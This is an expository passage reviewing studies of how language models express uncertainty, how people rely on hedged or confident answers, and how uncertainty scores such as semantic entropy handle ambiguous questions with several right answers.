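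The experiment also can't show whether a good indicator would help, because high confidence appeared on right and wrong answers alike and so didn't help distinguish them. Participants also had no decision to make, which Warren and colleagues note may have given them less reason to pay attention to the indicators.

### First person, impersonal, words and numbers

In a 2024 experiment, Kim and colleagues varied the wording of the hedge. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, report that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement that there was uncertainty. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, say that the hedges didn't improve accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with a drop in reliance on wrong answers in particular.

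The choice between words and numbers can affect decisions even when readers understand the words. In *Words or Numbers?* (2025), an experiment that didn't involve AI, people valued options with a medium to high chance of success less when the chance was given in words. This seems to have happened even when they translated the phrase into the intended number. So someone who knows that "likely" means 70% might still act more cautiously when told "likely" than when told "70%". OpenAI's default preference for conversational hedges could have this side effect.

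The experiment by Warren and colleagues seems to show the opposite, since labels produced more trust than percentages. But the labels and percentages may not have expressed the same confidence, as "high confidence" could easily sound stronger than 85%.

### The same hedge in different languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, began by studying how models express certainty in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They gave three models multiple-choice exam questions and prompted them to include a phrase of certainty or doubt in each answer. Human raters, or a classifier trained on their ratings, labeled each phrase weak, moderate or strong. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases were weak, such as "I think", while in Mandarin 80% were strong.

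They then recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of English and French, English and German, and English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in each language. After each question, the person saw only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Because the answer was hidden, people had to judge by the wording.

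| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strong phrases | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated overreliance | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The last row is the product of the first two, calculated before rounding. It estimates how often a person who sees a strongly worded answer will rely on it and be misled. The error rates are for the exam questions, but the reliance rates are for geography questions.

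Participants relied more on every kind of phrase in Japanese than in English, including hedges, so GPT-4o's frequent hedging in Japanese protected them less than an English speaker might expect. This may be because "I think" is such a common way to soften a statement in Japanese that it signals little doubt. Leaving out the phrase can also increase reliance, since Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones.

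It is less clear whether people rely too much overall. GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right 89% of the time, but people relied on that wording 66% of the time. Relying on it more often could be reasonable if looking up the answer is slow and a mistake does little harm. The evidence of overreliance is stronger for Llama-3.1-8B, whose strongly worded answers were wrong 38% of the time in English and 70% in Japanese.

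### Putting the hedge on the right answers

Poelitz and colleagues tested whether the placement of hedges matters. They showed 210 people in the UK recordings in which a person tells an AI system which puzzle piece to place, without seeing its board. After each move, participants said whether they would accept it or step in, for example by undoing it or asking for an explanation. They were in five groups, and each group saw the same moves with different information:

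| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message and description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped because they could compare it with the instruction. Hedges on about half of the wrong moves helped further, and people who saw them could tell right moves from wrong ones about as well as people who could see the board.

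To place these hedges well, the researchers used their knowledge of which moves were wrong, information no real system would have. In the fourth group, they added the same hedge whenever the model's stated beliefs about the pieces were spread widely enough. People in this group accepted 60% of right moves, compared with 79% with the description alone, and 50% of wrong moves, compared with 57%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the fourth group was significantly worse than the third at telling right moves from wrong ones.

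The uncertainty score in this test was very poor at picking out wrong moves. Of the 42 moves it flagged, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so the hedges were placed almost at random. The experiment shows that badly placed hedges can make people reject good answers. It does not show how well people would do with a score that ranks answers as well as the best scores in benchmark tests.

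### Showing which part is uncertain

A model's answer can be reliable in one sentence and doubtful in the next, so showing uncertainty for each part might help. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people who had university degrees but did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a model that was wrong on four of them. One group saw no information about the model's uncertainty. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or a colour behind each word that was darker when the word's token probability was lower.

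The coloured words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Scores for each step left agreement about the same but reduced checking. People who saw these scores clicked links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group with no uncertainty display. Scores for steps or for the whole answer also made people less confident in their own answers.

None of the displays significantly changed final accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. One likely reason is that the model was often overconfident when it was wrong. The reduced checking is a concern because people who see a detailed display of doubt may not search for evidence when they otherwise would have. But the group that checked more wasn't significantly more accurate on these questions.

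### Learning what a score means

In most of these studies, people see only a few answers and never find out how reliable the scores are. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 trials each, with immediate feedback. On each trial, participants saw moving dots for a second, then an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score, and judged whether the claim was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

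Li and Steyvers modelled the judgements with the equation

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c},$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence, $v$ is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, $b$ is baseline trust and $w$ is sensitivity to the score. At the start, $b$ was about 0.60 and $w$ about 0.69, so people took a stated 50% to mean about 65%. The model then adjusts both values after each piece of feedback. This has the same form as the correction that Yeh and colleagues fitted by computer to rewrite hedges.

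People learned quickly. The share of correct judgements rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten with an overconfident AI, and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. When high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, people reached only 69%, and 44% of them never really learned the pattern.

This suggests that regular users can correct for a consistent bias, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The scores separated right from wrong claims so well that a perfect observer could have judged 97% of them correctly. Chatbot users see much noisier scores and often don't find out whether an answer was right.

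### Fluent answers and wrong advice

Even an answer with no stated confidence can make people more certain. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who could always decline to answer. According to PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, the questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong.

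Constantin (2026) reports in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* that people's confidence nearly doubled when AI was available, while the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3% and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. If both percentages are shares of all questions, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%.

Accuracy fell partly because the study was designed so that anyone who followed the advice would be wrong. The near disappearance of "I don't know" is more informative, and it happened whether people asked for the advice or were shown it automatically. When people were rewarded for accuracy and penalized for errors, they followed the advice less and declined to answer more often, though still far less often than they did without AI. Experiments with nothing at stake may therefore exaggerate overreliance.

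*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people in which AI advice that disagreed with their judgement was linked to lower confidence, especially among those who rejected the advice. This result may differ from the one for obscure film questions because these people already had an answer, while many people asked the film questions had none.

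In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people use a health assistant that gave false information, such as a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. People trusted the assistant more when its style was more conversational. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that a small warning icon wasn't enough to counter this effect, and that trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the claim. Nearly half did so when checking was optional.

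Yazan (2026) likewise found that a warm style indirectly increased reliance by making people agree more with wrong answers, even though they could search the web. Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, not on the answer itself. Hedges may therefore have the least effect on people who already trust chatbots, although they need them most.

### The cost of rejecting right answers

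More hedging can reduce errors but still leave people worse off. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier work in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to a system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because they couldn't tell correct answers from incorrect ones with similar scores.

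Suppose a share $q$ of a model's answers are right, and hedging lowers acceptance of right answers by $a$ points and of wrong answers by $b$ points. If accepting a wrong answer is $L$ times as costly as rejecting a right one, hedging is worthwhile when

$$(1-q)\,b\,L > q\,a.$$

In the puzzle experiment, hedges based on the model's uncertainty lowered acceptance by 18.5 points for right moves and 6.9 for wrong ones, compared with the description alone. Only 36% of the moves were right, so these hedges would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong move did more than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the same changes in acceptance would be worthwhile only if it did more than 24 times as much harm. The well-placed hedges lowered acceptance by 4.9 points for right moves and 20.7 for wrong ones, so with the more accurate model they would be worthwhile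 if it did more than about twice as much harm.

These ratios are rough, because the changes in acceptance are uncertain and people might behave differently with a more accurate model. But they show why experiments with many planted errors can make hedging look more useful than it would be in ordinary use. A ratio of 24 could be realistic for a drug dose but is unlikely to be for a film's release year.

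## Why an ambiguous question defeats a single uncertainty score

Disney has made two well-known films called *The Jungle Book*. Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 cartoon, and Scarlett Johansson voiced it in the 2016 remake. Suppose a user asks a model who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The model can answer correctly for either film, and it names Holloway in half of its samples and Johansson in the other half. Another user asks a second model specifically about the 1967 film. It names Holloway half the time and Sebastian Cabot, who voiced the panther, the other half.

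Semantic entropy, the spread of the sampled answers over different meanings, is the same in both cases:

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.5\ln 0.5) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69 \text{ nats}.$$

Only the second model lacks knowledge. It should look the answer up or say that it is uncertain. The first model should name both actors or ask which film the user means, and a search wouldn't add any information. A program that receives only the number 0.69 can't choose between these responses.

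### Why entropy works when one answer is right

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain when a score like this tracks missing knowledge. They compare the model's distribution over answers, $p$, with a true distribution, $p^*$. For a question with one right answer, $p^*$ gives that answer a probability of 1. For a question with several, it divides the probability between them. The total uncertainty then has two parts:

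$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The first part is the entropy of the true distribution. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the model's probabilities match the true ones.

Tomov and colleagues are mainly interested in questions that have several right answers however clearly the user asks them, such as which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. The question about the snake is different, because the user could settle it by naming a film. But the formula still applies if $p^*$ stands for the share of users who mean each film. Suppose this is half and half. The table adds a third model, which almost always assumes the remake:

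| Question and model | Entropy of the model's answers | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either film, answers split between the two right actors | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1967 film, answers split between a right and a wrong actor | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Either film, 99% Johansson and 1% Holloway | 0.06 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

The third model's answers have almost no entropy, and its epistemic uncertainty is the largest, because it hardly ever gives the answer that half of the users want.

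When only one answer $y^*$ is right, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is $-\log p(y^*)$. High entropy then guarantees a gap in the model's knowledge. For example, if a question has two candidate answers and the entropy is 0.50 nats, the likelier answer has a probability of 80%. The right answer can't have a higher probability, so the epistemic part is at least $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.22 nats.

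Low entropy offers no such guarantee, since a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Tomov and colleagues show that this must be rare if the model is accurate on average. Suppose its entropy is below 0.2 nats on 80% of questions, so that its most likely answer to each of them has a probability of at least about 95%. Whenever that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most about 5%, so $-\log p(y^*)$ is at least about 3.0. If this quantity averages 0.3 over all questions, it can be that high on at most about a tenth of them. The model's most likely answer is then wrong on at most about one in eight of the low-entropy questions.

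This helps explain why entropy does well on trivia benchmarks. It also shows how much the second result depends on the model's accuracy. On a subject where the model repeats many misconceptions, the average would be much higher and the limit on confident errors would be too weak to be useful.

### Why the link fails when several answers are right

If several answers may be right, a model's epistemic uncertainty can't be determined from its own distribution alone. For any distribution $p$ over $K$ answers, the true distribution might be exactly $p$, in which case the epistemic uncertainty is zero. Or the only right answer might be the one to which the model gives the lowest probability. That probability is at most $1/K$, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least $\log K$. Both possibilities are consistent with the same $p$, so no formula that uses only $p$ can distinguish them, whether it is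 entropy or a more sophisticated version of it.

Measuring how much several models disagree doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one model always names Holloway and another always names Johansson. They disagree as much as two models can, but their average matches the true distribution exactly. By the formula, the pair has no epistemic uncertainty, even though each model leaves out an actor.

These worst-case results rule out a score that is right for every possible truth. Entropy could still be a good guide in practice if models' answers vary mostly when the models lack the relevant information, but experiments are needed to test whether this is so.

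### Tests with an estimated true distribution

Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known $p^*$ to test the theory, so they adapted two existing datasets into AmbigQA\* and MAQA\*. The original AmbigQA (Min and colleagues, 2020) contains real search queries annotated with their different readings and the answer to each. The original MAQA (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) contains questions that clearly call for several answers, such as who the judges were in the first series of *Britain's Got Talent*.

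The estimates of $p^*$ come from counting how often English Wikipedia connects each answer with the subject of the question. A program searched for passages that contained both, and a separate language model checked that each passage stated the fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so each answer gets roughly a third of the probability. For the name of a princess in *Frozen*, the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions. The resulting datasets have 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

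They then tested whether common scores could rank questions by the epistemic part of a model's uncertainty. The figures below are the chance that a score puts two questions in the right order; guessing would give 0.5. Each range covers six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. TriviaQA, where each question has one right answer, is the comparison.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
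| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Simple probe of hidden states | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Disagreement between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Iterative prompting puts a possible answer into the prompt and measures how much this changes the model's response, on the theory that the response won't change if the model has learned the facts. It was designed for questions with several right answers, but it did no better than the other methods. The proof doesn't cover the hidden-state probes, because they use more than the distribution over answers, but they also did poorly. AmbigQA\* was somewhat easier than MAQA\*, probably because many of its questions have one dominant answer.

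For questions with many equally good answers, some uncertainty scores were even higher when the model knew more. If a model is asked repeatedly to name one thing a fire needs, varying its answer among heat, fuel and oxygen brings it closer to the true distribution than repeating one of them, so high entropy is a sign of knowledge here.

The problem was worse with larger models on MAQA\*. As Gemma 3 grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the result for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models vary their answers mainly because they are guessing, so entropy still indicates ignorance. In their view, as a model learns all the right answers, more of its variation comes from switching between them.

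This test's weak point is its definition of knowledge. Tomov and colleagues found that models trained as assistants usually gave the same answer in nearly every sample, even when several were right. Suppose an assistant always answers "heat" to the question about the fire triangle. Every response is correct, and the model could probably list all three components if asked. But by their calculation, which gives a missing answer a probability of 1%, its epistemic uncertainty is about 1.9 nats, compared with 0.69 for the model that named the wrong actor half the time.

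Tomov and colleagues defend the counts by arguing that an ideal model would reproduce the frequencies in its training data, though they acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach this ideal. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026), which reuses both datasets, adds that counts don't confuse ambiguity with annotators' mistakes, as a measure based on annotator disagreement might. Both points are reasonable, but a user who asks for one component of the fire triangle doesn't care how often Wikipedia mentions each one. The near-chance results therefore show that these scores can't measure a model's distance from a reference distribution, not that they fail to predict wrong answers.

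### Predicting wrong answers instead

The original MAQA study did test how well uncertainty scores predict wrong answers, and its results were less discouraging. Yang and colleagues wrote 2,042 questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common sense. They asked models to list all the right answers, measured how many of the listed items were correct, and compared the results with those for similar single-answer questions.

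Most scores predicted correctness less well when a question had several answers, but the size of the drop varied. On general-knowledge questions, the AUROC of the entropy of an answer's first token fell from 0.72 to 0.64 for Qwen1.5-7B but stayed at 0.69 for a Mistral model of the same size. Consistency between responses remained a reliable guide to correctness. The confidence that models stated in words or numbers was often too high, and on reasoning tasks they became overconfident after writing a first answer.

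The form of the question explains part of the difference from Tomov and colleagues' findings. A model that has to list all three judges can give the same list every time, so if its lists vary, the cause is probably a lack of knowledge. When the question asks for only one judge, the model could give three different names and be right each time. Yang and colleagues also found that models concentrated probability on a few tokens even when many answers were valid.

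But the form of the question can't be the whole explanation. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, asked for a single answer and still found only a modest loss. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions, with GPT-5 producing drafts and human annotators checking them:

- A clear question with one right answer, like one about the Indo-Aryan language that people mainly speak in the Jammu region and that India added to its list of official languages in 2003.
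- A question with several right answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
- A question with a missing detail, such as which language people mainly speak "in that region". The only response that counted as right was to ask for the detail or decline to answer.

Keeping the subject and length similar matters because harder topics or longer answers could otherwise change a score's performance. The prediction rejection ratios below are averaged over three open models. Each ratio is the share of the possible gain from discarding uncertain answers that a score achieves. The column for missing details also includes the clear questions, and the last column combines all three types.

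| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | Missing details | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Average token entropy | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Semantic density | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Stated probability | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

Semantic density measures how much of the model's probability falls on answers close in meaning to its main answer. Its performance fell more than semantic entropy's when several answers were right, as one would expect, because it counts probability on other right answers as uncertainty about the main one.

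Semantic entropy lost very little, and for the Llama model it improved slightly. Since the models had to name only one answer, the main difference from the test by Tomov and colleagues is what the score was used to predict. Assistants' tendency to settle on one answer may also have helped. If a model that knows both Civil War factions nearly always names the Royalists, variation in its answers is still a sign of guessing. A model trained to give more varied answers would lose this advantage.

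Missing details caused a larger drop. The models almost never asked for the detail, so nearly all of their responses to these questions counted as wrong. To do well, a score had to show more uncertainty on incomplete questions than on clear ones that the model answered correctly. The scores only partly did this, because a model that picks one region without saying so can give a consistent answer with high probability. The stated probability held up best, perhaps because a model that rereads the question with its proposed answer can detect that "that region" refers to nothing. The question about the snake has no such clue, so the scores might do worse on it.

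### Adding ambiguity to an error predictor

If ambiguity makes an uncertainty score harder to interpret, labelling the ambiguous questions for an error predictor should improve its predictions. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested this in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, using six uncertainty scores, five models and three datasets. One ambiguous question was "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" Both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are acceptable answers, so a model may give both without making an error.

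They first trained a small network to predict errors from the uncertainty scores. In one improved version, two such networks specialize in ambiguous and unambiguous questions, and the program combines their predictions:

$$\hat{c} = (1-\hat{a})\,E_u(x) + \hat{a}\,E_a(x).$$

Here $x$ stands for the uncertainty scores, $E_u$ and $E_a$ are the networks for unambiguous and ambiguous questions, and $\hat{a}$ is the probability that the question is ambiguous, according to another trained model. They also tried replacing $\hat{a}$ with the labels in the dataset, so that each question went entirely to one network. These are some prediction rejection ratios for Qwen3-14B:

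| Score and dataset | No ambiguity information | Dataset's labels | Predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| Iterative prompting, TriviaQA | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |
| All six scores, AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| All six scores, TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

Using predicted ambiguity raised several scores by more than 10 points, including semantic entropy on TriviaQA. But the weakest scores gained the most, and all six together improved by only one or two points.

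The predictions also often helped more than the labels, which is suspicious. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. This could explain a small advantage, but hardly the result for iterative prompting, where the predictions raised the ratio from 0.204 to 0.568 and the labels didn't help at all. The ambiguity predictor may have used other uncertainty scores and features of the model's answers, which would help predict errors even if they were unrelated to ambiguity. The gains with the labels, at most five points in the table, are probably a better estimate of what knowing about ambiguity adds.

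One example raises the same doubt. The question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two accepted answers, 256 and 21. Semantic entropy alone led to a predicted error of 74%, and adding ambiguity correctly lowered this to 0%. But the ambiguity predictor gave the question only a 53% chance of being ambiguous, compared with 44% for an unambiguous question about the number of lines in a sonnet. Its AUROC for ambiguity was about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA.

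The third dataset contains yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. Using the labels raised the ratio for semantic entropy from 0.086 to 0.968. This is mostly because both "yes" and "no" were marked right for a disputed question, so the model couldn't get it wrong. The test set also had only 100 questions.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues mention that about 16% of TriviaQA's questions are underspecified. Tomov and colleagues used TriviaQA as their example of a dataset without this problem, so their comparison is imperfect. But a minority of unclear questions can't explain such a large difference in results.

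### Splitting the score in two

Another approach is to divide the entropy itself into two parts. The standard method imagines several versions of a model, with different parameters $\theta$, that all answer the same question:

$$H(Y \mid X) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[H(Y \mid X, \theta)\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta \mid X)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The first term, the expected entropy, is the average uncertainty in each version's predictions. The second, the mutual information, measures how much those predictions differ between versions. If every version assigns equal probability to heads and tails, the uncertainty is all aleatoric. If half the versions assign all their probability to one birthday and the other half to another, the uncertainty is all epistemic, because the right training data would have removed it.

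This is difficult to apply to language models because training many versions is very expensive. With only one version, there is no disagreement to measure, so the second term is zero. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that the formula then counts all doubt as aleatoric, including doubt from missing knowledge. The model that confused the snake with the panther would therefore seem to have no gap in its knowledge.

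Hou and colleagues, whose method compares the answers to several clarified versions $C$ of a question, vary the question instead of the model. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, write the result as

$$H(Y \mid X) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C\bigl[H(Y \mid X, C)\bigr]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{I(Y;C \mid X)}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

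The equation has the same form, but the aleatoric and epistemic terms are swapped. Disagreement now comes from different readings of the question, so it counts as aleatoric, while any uncertainty that remains once the question is clear counts as epistemic.

For the snake, the two clarified questions name the 1967 and 2016 films. If a model answers each with certainty, the remaining doubt is zero and the disagreement is 0.69 nats. Now suppose that it is certain about the 1967 film, but for the 2016 film it names Johansson half the time and Idris Elba, who voiced the tiger, the other half. The pooled answers are 50% Holloway, 25% Johansson and 25% Elba, and the entropy divides as follows:

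$$\underbrace{1.04}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{0.35}_{\text{doubt about the cast}} + \underbrace{0.69}_{\text{doubt about which film}}.$$

The program could ask which film the user means and look up the cast only if the user means the 2016 one. This method can also detect ambiguity when the model's answers never vary. A model that always assumes the remake would have zero entropy on the original question, but the clarified versions would still produce two different actors.

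The method misses the ambiguity if the model that writes the clarifications leaves out the 1967 film. It also doesn't separate a missing fact from a choice of right answers. The question about the fire triangle has only one reading, so no clarification would stop a model from varying between heat, fuel and oxygen. The formula would then count up to $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats, as missing knowledge, although every answer is right.

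### Spectral uncertainty

Walha and colleagues keep the clarified questions but measure how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into groups of equivalent answers. Strict grouping can exaggerate disagreement when one answer implies another. In an example from *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026), "in the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century".

Walha and colleagues use the von Neumann entropy, as kernel language entropy does, and prove that the total entropy still divides exactly into the average entropy within readings and a remainder for the differences between readings. The proof works for any concave measure of uncertainty. With such a measure, pooling several distributions never gives less uncertainty than the average of their individual uncertainties, so the remainder is never negative.

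To test the ambiguity part, they checked whether it could pick out ambiguous questions in AmbigQA and in AmbigInst, a synthetic set of instructions. GPT-4o wrote the clarifications for both methods that needed them. These are the AUROCs:

| Score | AmbigQA, Phi-4 | AmbigQA, Llama 4 | AmbigInst, Phi-4 | AmbigInst, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Hou and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
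| Spectral uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

On AmbigQA, semantic entropy was no better than guessing at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. Both methods that use clarified questions did better, but still missed a lot. The test used only 200 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of about ±0.08, and spectral uncertainty's advantage there could be due to chance. Its advantage on AmbigInst is much larger.

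The total spectral score also predicted errors well. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.92 for Phi-4, compared with 0.89 for the method by Hou and colleagues and 0.85 for semantic entropy. However, the two methods with clarifications had an advantage. They used GPT-4o and ten answers for each of up to ten clarified questions, while semantic entropy used ten answers in all. Part of the improvement could come from the extra answers or from GPT-4o's better understanding of the questions. The extra computation would be hard to justify for every chatbot question, but it might be reasonable before an agent does something it can't undo.

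### A three-way split

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, propose three sources of uncertainty instead of two: the input, the model's knowledge and the randomness of sampling. They vary one source at a time and compute semantic entropy over the resulting answers. To vary the input, they use GPT-5-nano to write five paraphrases of the question. To vary the knowledge, they give the question to five versions of the model, each with a small set of additional weights from a separate training run. For sampling, they have one model answer the same question five times.

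Each result is supposed to suggest a remedy, such as a clarifying question for the first, a search for the second and different sampling settings for the third. The table shows how well each predicted wrong answers on TriviaQA and on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, by AUROC:

| Source | TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
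| Input | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Knowledge | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Sampling | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

The knowledge score was useless on trivia, where missing facts should matter most, probably because the five versions were nearly identical. They all started from the same model and had brief extra training on the same data, so they would share most of the original model's gaps and misconceptions.

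The input score measures sensitivity to phrasing, which is useful for predicting errors on trivia but is weak evidence that the user should clarify anything. Taparia and colleagues call it input ambiguity, but they tell GPT-5-nano to preserve the question's meaning when paraphrasing it. Every paraphrase of the question about the snake would therefore still leave it unclear which film the user means, and a model that always assumes the remake would get a score of zero. A clear question could also get a high score if rewording it easily changes the model's answer. Hou and colleagues instead change the meaning deliberately so that each version has only one reading.

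The three scores also don't add up to a total. Taparia and colleagues say that the sources overlap, since an ambiguous prompt can also make sampling more variable, and they present the split as a diagnostic tool. On TriviaQA, the error rate was 17% when the input and sampling scores were both low and 83% when both were high, so combining the two scores helps find wrong answers but doesn't establish why they were wrong.

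### Whether "aleatoric" and "epistemic" still make sense

Hou and colleagues could swap the labels in the standard formula because the two terms don't have fixed meanings. In *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-Language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue that the accepted definitions contradict each other and are too limited for models that talk with users.

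Their simplest example is a learner that has narrowed the probability of an event down to two possibilities, 0% or 100%. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between plausible models would say it is at its maximum, because the two remaining models disagree completely. Those who define it by how many models are still plausible would say it is close to its minimum, because the learner has ruled out everything in between. A third group would base their answer on how much similar training data the learner has seen.

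Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. More data won't remove the error, so some researchers call it irreducible and therefore aleatoric. Others point out that fitting a curve would remove it.

Conversations make the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty even less clear. When a user asks about the snake without naming a film, knowing more about films won't reveal which one they mean, so the uncertainty is irreducible given only that message. But the model can ask, and once the user says "the old one", the uncertainty is gone. Kirchhof and colleagues cite an argument from engineering, by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), that uncertainty counts as reducible until someone decides to stop gathering information. On this view, "reducible" and "irreducible" describe what a person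 intends to do about the uncertainty rather than a property of the uncertainty itself.

In a benchmark of simulated data, Dai and colleagues raise the "irreducible" error, the part that no predictor can avoid, by hiding more of the facts about each case. The irreducible error in predicting whether a company will default can therefore change with what the description includes, even though the company itself has not changed.

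Kirchhof and colleagues also cite evidence that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate in practice. In tests on image classifiers, standard estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they carried almost the same information. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the division "too crude" for language models but accepts it as a conceptual starting point.

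Kirchhof and colleagues want researchers to study what the user has left out, which questions a model should ask, and how its answer can describe the remaining possibilities, rather than refine the two numbers. One of their examples is "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", where the date depends on the country. They report that Min and colleagues found ambiguity in 56% of the test questions in a dataset of Google searches. More training can't remove this uncertainty because it doesn't reveal what the user meant, which sometimes even the user doesn't know.

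Kirchhof and colleagues also consider arguments against their own position. The two terms are still useful during training, especially for choosing which new examples to collect, since labelling more examples of a coin toss would be pointless. They also quickly indicate what a method is for, provided that researchers define them each time. Learning when to ask might not need a new field of research, because a model could learn this from records of past conversations, such as customer service chats where an agent has to fill in a form. Kirchhof and colleagues accept this for routine exchanges, but warn that a model might then ask for something the user had already told it. They also concede that numbers are better than a written explanation when another program has to act on the result, for example by withholding an answer when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

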